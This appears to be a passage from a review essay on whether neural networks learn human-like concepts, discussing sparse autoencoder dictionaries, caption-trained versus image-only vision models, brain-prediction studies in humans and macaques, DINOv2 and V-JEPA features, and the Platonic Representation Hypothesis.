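Human concepts can even determine which dictionary researchers keep. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess network trained on human games. The researchers tried dictionaries of many sizes and tracked how well the best single features matched 93 labelled chess concepts, because a dictionary can have low reconstruction error without capturing the structure of chess. This makes sense for finding features that match known concepts, but a dictionary chosen this way isn't independent evidence that the network uses those concepts. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse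 autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, in practice defines a concept by a description in natural language, so anything people can't describe doesn't count as a concept.

*From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, separates two questions: whether a dictionary contains a feature that tracks a given property of the board, and whether all the labelled features together are enough to rebuild the board. The second is more demanding because it exposes gaps that a few well-chosen examples would hide, but it still uses the human description of the board as the target.

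A test of what lies outside the labels would have to start from the model's own performance. *From States to Dynamics* uses a suitable measure, the loss recovered, to judge whole dictionaries. It replaces a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and calculates

(H_SAE − H₀) / (H_clean − H₀),

where H is the model's prediction error with the reconstruction, with the activations set to zero, and with the activations untouched. If these errors are 2.2, 4 and 2, the dictionary recovers 90% of the loss. Researchers could repeat the calculation using only the features that people have managed to describe. If the figure fell from 90% to 85%, the undescribed features would matter little to the model's predictions, however many there were. If it fell to 30%, most of what the model uses would still lack a description, and it would be worth finding out whether those features are artefacts,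 undiscovered facts or something people can't express.

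## Vision models and learned world models

Proteins and chess positions differ from text in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Image models allow a cleaner comparison because developers can train the same model design on the same pictures with and without captions. If human text is what makes a model's concepts human, the concepts of the version trained without captions should match people's less well.

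### The same pictures with and without captions

*SLIP* (2021) introduced a set of Facebook models that make this comparison possible. Some learn from pictures alone. A program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it differently, and the network learns to give the two copies similar vectors. Others learn as OpenAI's CLIP does, by matching each picture to its caption. A third group does both. Each method comes in three sizes, and all nine models trained on the same pictures.

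Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, used vision models to predict activity in the visual areas of people's brains and the feelings they reported when looking at pictures. When the models' design and training pictures were held constant, they found no evidence that training with captions improved predictions of brain activity, but strong evidence that it improved predictions of feelings.

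The second result held up in a larger study, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), *The perceptual primacy of feeling*. They took 180 vision networks and fitted a regression from each network's activations to people's average ratings of how arousing, pleasant or beautiful a picture was. Their score allows for the fact that people disagree:

share explained = r² / r_split²

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and r_split measures how well the average ratings from two halves of the raters agree. For beauty ratings of one set of 900 pictures, r averaged 0.746 across 72 networks and r_split was 0.989, so the networks explained about 57% of the explainable variance in the ratings.

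The best network without captions explained 73% on average, and the best CLIP model 87%. Captions account for only part of that gap, because CLIP also learned from more pictures (400 million, compared with 14 million). The SLIP models were all trained on the same number of pictures, and the ones with captions still did better.

Even so, networks could account for most of the predictable variation in people's feelings without captions or category labels. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did equally well with or without the labels, with average correlations of 0.685 and 0.688. Captions may help with the rest because people's descriptions of a picture partly reflect how they feel about it.

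Predicting human beauty ratings accurately doesn't show that a network has a concept of beauty. The regression is fitted to those ratings, so it could combine many features that individually have nothing to do with beauty.

### A comparison with monkeys

Language models can predict activity in human visual areas from captions alone, which some researchers have taken as a sign that language shapes human vision. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by comparing four people with six macaques, which have no language. The people and macaques saw the same 1,000 photographs. The researchers gave vision models the photographs and gave language models captions written by people. The table shows how well each kind of model predicted the brain activity, with higher scores being better.

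| Brain area | Vision only | Vision trained with captions | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, higher visual areas | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, higher visual areas | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human, early visual areas | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual areas (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted responses in the macaques' higher visual areas about as well as in the human ones, so their success with people doesn't show that language has shaped the human visual system. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues think language instead reflects the structure of what we see. Things that look alike often get similar descriptions, so a network trained on images and one trained on text end up grouping them similarly. This fits Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

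About two thirds of the explainable activity in the people's higher visual areas was shared with the macaques and at least one model. Of the part found only in people, the best vision model alone accounted for 18.4 percentage points and the best language model alone for 14.6. If language were what distinguished human vision from macaque vision, we would expect the language model to explain more of this part.

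This comparison is less tightly controlled than the one with SLIP, since the models had different designs and training data. It also uses photographs of everyday scenes, so it can't test concepts such as "promise". The researchers cite other work in which language models failed to predict how visual areas respond to events that unfold over time, or to more abstract properties of a picture.

### Why other studies give captions more credit

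Other researchers have found that training with captions makes a network more like the brain. According to *Natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models*, a CLIP model explained up to 79% of the variance in small regions of visual cortex, significantly more than a network of the same design trained to sort ImageNet photographs into labelled categories.

Replacing the ImageNet network with CLIP changes both the training data and the task. CLIP trains on several hundred times as many pictures, and they are more varied. Its captions may mention several objects and how they relate, while an ImageNet label names just one object. Language also plays a part in the ImageNet network's training, since people chose and named the categories. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* cites earlier findings that training data and objective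 often matter more than a network's design for its match with brains and behaviour, so the number of pictures, their variety and the captions could each produce the gain.

The CLIP study included comparisons that controlled for the size and diversity of the data, and it attributes its results to both captions and diversity. Its published code, *clip2brain*, lists SLIP models among the comparisons. Conwell, Prince and colleagues may therefore have tested some of the same models, and their disagreement with the CLIP study could come from the brain regions each group chose or how each fitted its predictions.

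*High-level visual representations in the human brain* describes a third result, from networks that learned to turn a picture into the vector that a language model produces for its caption. These networks matched the brain better than many leading vision models despite training on far fewer pictures, so the amount of data can't explain their advantage. But their task also differed from those of the other models, and a rich summary of a whole scene might be a better training target than a category label even without language. A fairer control would give the same network an equally rich target derived from the pictures alone.

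In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude that language also affects human vision, based on network comparisons and on people with brain lesions. If they are right, captions could make a network more like people by passing on an influence that language has on our vision. The evidence as a whole suggests that captions make a vision model's judgements somewhat more like people's, but that much of its resemblance to human vision arises without them.

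### A dictionary for a model without captions

A network could match the brain's overall pattern of activity and still contain features that nobody can describe. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the features of DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images, in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. DINOv2 represents each image with 261 vectors, most of which stand for small patches of the image.

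Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.4 million photographs. It learned 32,000 features, used eight of them for each vector, and explained over 88% of the variance. To interpret the features, the researchers focused on those that contributed most to three tasks.

The 50 most important features for outlining objects all responded along edges and contours. The features for judging depth fell into three main groups, which the researchers separated by altering the pictures and recording which features changed. One group responded to converging lines, another to shadows, and the third to sudden changes in the fineness of texture. All three are familiar cues from the study of human vision, although DINOv2 never received any information about depth.

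One of the most important features for recognising a rabbit in a photograph was active on the patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. When Fel and colleagues covered up the rabbit, the feature stopped responding to the background, so it was not simply a background feature. They call this an "Elsewhere" concept, which means roughly "this patch isn't the rabbit, but there is a rabbit in the picture".

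People have no word for this idea but can explain it in one sentence, so it is only an unnamed concept. Someone who looked only at where the feature was active would have mislabelled it, and might have concluded that DINOv2 recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

Hundreds of other features were active only in the registers, four extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. Some of these tracked properties of the whole picture that a photographer would recognise, such as lighting, motion blur or wide-angle lens distortion.

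This is good evidence that human-like visual features can develop without human text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports meaningful features in DINOv2, and these remained useful for recognising pictures unlike those in the training set. But Fel and colleagues selected features through tasks that people had defined, so the features they describe are probably easier to name than a typical one of the 32,000.

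### Directions or regions

Fel and colleagues doubt that a list of directions is the right description of DINOv2 at all. Such a list assumes that only a few features are active at once and that their directions are nearly at right angles. Several of their findings fit this picture poorly:

- Many directions were more alike than random directions would be, and the features for a given task were especially close together.
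- Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Each pair looks more like the two ends of one scale than like two separate features.
- Three features were active across the whole dataset. They encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.
- The vectors for the patches of one picture formed a smooth, connected cloud with few dimensions, even without the information about position.

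They propose that each vector is a sum of mixtures. One mixture might place a patch among animals, another among colours and a third among textures. Each mixture combines a few typical examples, which they call archetypes:

v = Σ_h Σ_i w_hi a_hi, where w_hi ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_hi = 1 for each h.

Here h is the kind of property, a_hi is an archetype of that kind, and w_hi is its weight. A patch of rabbit fur might be 90% rabbit and 10% fox among the animals, 80% brown and 20% white among the colours, and entirely fluffy among the textures. Attention could produce such sums naturally, because each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds the heads' results.

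On this account, a concept is a region around an archetype, so it has a maximum strength, even though a vector can be moved along a direction without limit. A researcher who kept moving a vector along a "rabbit" direction to strengthen the concept would eventually push it outside the region where it means anything.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Fel and colleagues required every direction in their dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the dictionary more stable but may also crowd the directions together. Another possible cause they mention is that the activations vary much more in some directions than others, so the autoencoder devotes more features to those directions.

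If the theory is right, some features that seem to have no name may be arbitrary points inside a region whose archetypes are easy to name. That wouldn't make DINOv2's concepts any less human, since the theory draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's account of human concepts as regions in a space.

### Predicting vectors instead of pixels

DINOv2 learned from still pictures. With a world-model objective, a network learns to predict a missing or future part of its environment, and Meta's V-JEPA does this with video. It predicts a vector for each hidden region of a video, without having to produce the region's pixels or describe it in words.

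Training involves three networks. An encoder E turns the visible part of the video, x, into vectors. A predictor P uses them to estimate the vectors for the hidden part, y. A second encoder, E′, computes the actual vectors for y, and training reduces the distance between the two:

L = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

The encoders could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every video the same vector. To discourage this, E′ is a slowly updated copy of E, and training doesn't adjust E′ directly to reduce the prediction error.

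*Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* explains why researchers moved away from predicting pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually so similar that a network can predict them well without learning much about what a picture shows. Predicting higher-level features forces the network to form more abstract representations. For example, if part of a video of a tree on a windy day is hidden, a network could not predict where every leaf will be, but it could predict that the hidden part contains moving leaves.

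V-JEPA's input and target contain no words, and training determines what the target vectors encode. It is therefore further from human language than any text model that reasons in vectors. The argument that a model must keep human distinctions because it has to output human words doesn't apply to V-JEPA.

Researchers can test what a video model predicts by using a method from research on infants. They show the model two videos of a ball rolling behind a screen. When the screen lifts, the ball is still there in one video and gone in the other. If the model's prediction error is consistently higher for the impossible version, it has learned something about object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when hidden.

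*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA understands intuitive physics in both synthetic and real videos, without any further training for the tests. The paper concludes that such knowledge doesn't have to be built in, because a general learning method can produce it. The result varies with the model's size, the training videos and the exact prediction task, and V-JEPA isn't accurate under all conditions. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests that training on video alone may not be enough.

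These results support the view that the structure of the world leads models to certain concepts, since V-JEPA learned to predict that objects persist without training on text. But prediction error doesn't show how the model represents what it predicts. V-JEPA might represent lasting objects, or it might have learned many separate rules about how patterns move across a screen. The tests also cover only physical principles that people already know.

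### The lack of dictionaries for world models

Dictionary learning could help here, but there seems to be very little such work on world models, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a dictionary for V-JEPA.

The closest example is *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It points out that interpretability methods for language models rely on a readable output vocabulary, which makes it fairly easy to check what a feature means. Robot movements don't provide that check, and the model's features may not separate into clean concepts.

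The study therefore compares features with events in recordings of the robot's behaviour, such as the moment when it grasps something. The events are defined independently of the autoencoder, so a match is informative. But people choose the events, so the selection problem from chess and proteins also applies here. These robots also receive instructions in language, so they couldn't show what features develop without language.

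Vocabulary projection isn't possible for V-JEPA because it has no unembedding. Researchers could instead describe its features from the video clips that activate them most strongly, then test how much of the model's accuracy depends on the described features, as they could for Othello-GPT.

### Do different models converge?

Researchers don't need to describe any features to check whether a vision model and a language model organise the same things in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text.

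One of their measures uses mutual nearest neighbours. The researchers take a set of pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find the k items closest to each item in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_vision(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Suppose k is 2. The vision model places a photograph of a husky closest to a wolf and a fox, and the language model places its caption closest to a wolf and a sledge. One of the two neighbours is the same, so the husky scores 0.5.

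In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 picture-text pairs and 204 pairs of models. They worried that large models might score higher for reasons unrelated to what the models represent.

One such reason is width, the number of dimensions in each vector. Some measures compare the overall geometry of the two models, and these give positive scores even to unrelated sets of vectors. The spurious score grows with the ratio of dimensions to items, which reached 8 in this experiment. The mutual nearest-neighbour measure is much less affected. With k = 10, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours on average (k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023).

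The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances to find a good match by luck, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which text went with which picture and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores arise by chance. They then took the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calculated

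corrected score = max((score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

If a pair of models scores 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

The table shows how closely each measure followed the language models' ability, as a correlation, before and after this correction.

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall geometry | 0.89 | 0.39 |
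| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the convergence in neighbours remained. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items are close to each other, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on these local relationships. They found the same pattern between language models and video models, although only the two larger sizes of video model showed a clear trend.

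These correlations show that agreement between models tends to rise with their ability, but they don't measure how much the models agree. The correlation could be high even if two models went from sharing only one neighbour in ten to sharing two.

### Shared neighbours and shared concepts

Two models can also share neighbours but have different concepts. A vision model may place the husky near the wolf because they have similar ears and fur, while a language model may do so because people write about both in similar sentences. The score is the same whether or not either model has a feature for "canine".

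The training data are another reason for caution, because people took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and wrote the text that goes with them. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues suggest that vision and language models may agree partly because their training data from the internet overlap. Of the five families of vision models that Gröger and colleagues tested, two were versions of CLIP, which learned directly from captions, and a third learned from human labels. The other two, including DINOv2, learned from neither.

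There is some evidence that vision networks converge with the human brain as well as with each other. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly affected its similarity to the brain.

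But ten dimensions can't hold many separate concepts, and a match with brain activity doesn't show what those dimensions represent. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* treats it as an open question whether the shared part consists of categories such as "animal" or of simpler properties such as edges and colours. If the shared part is mostly edges and colours, networks could converge on it completely and still form very different concepts from ours.
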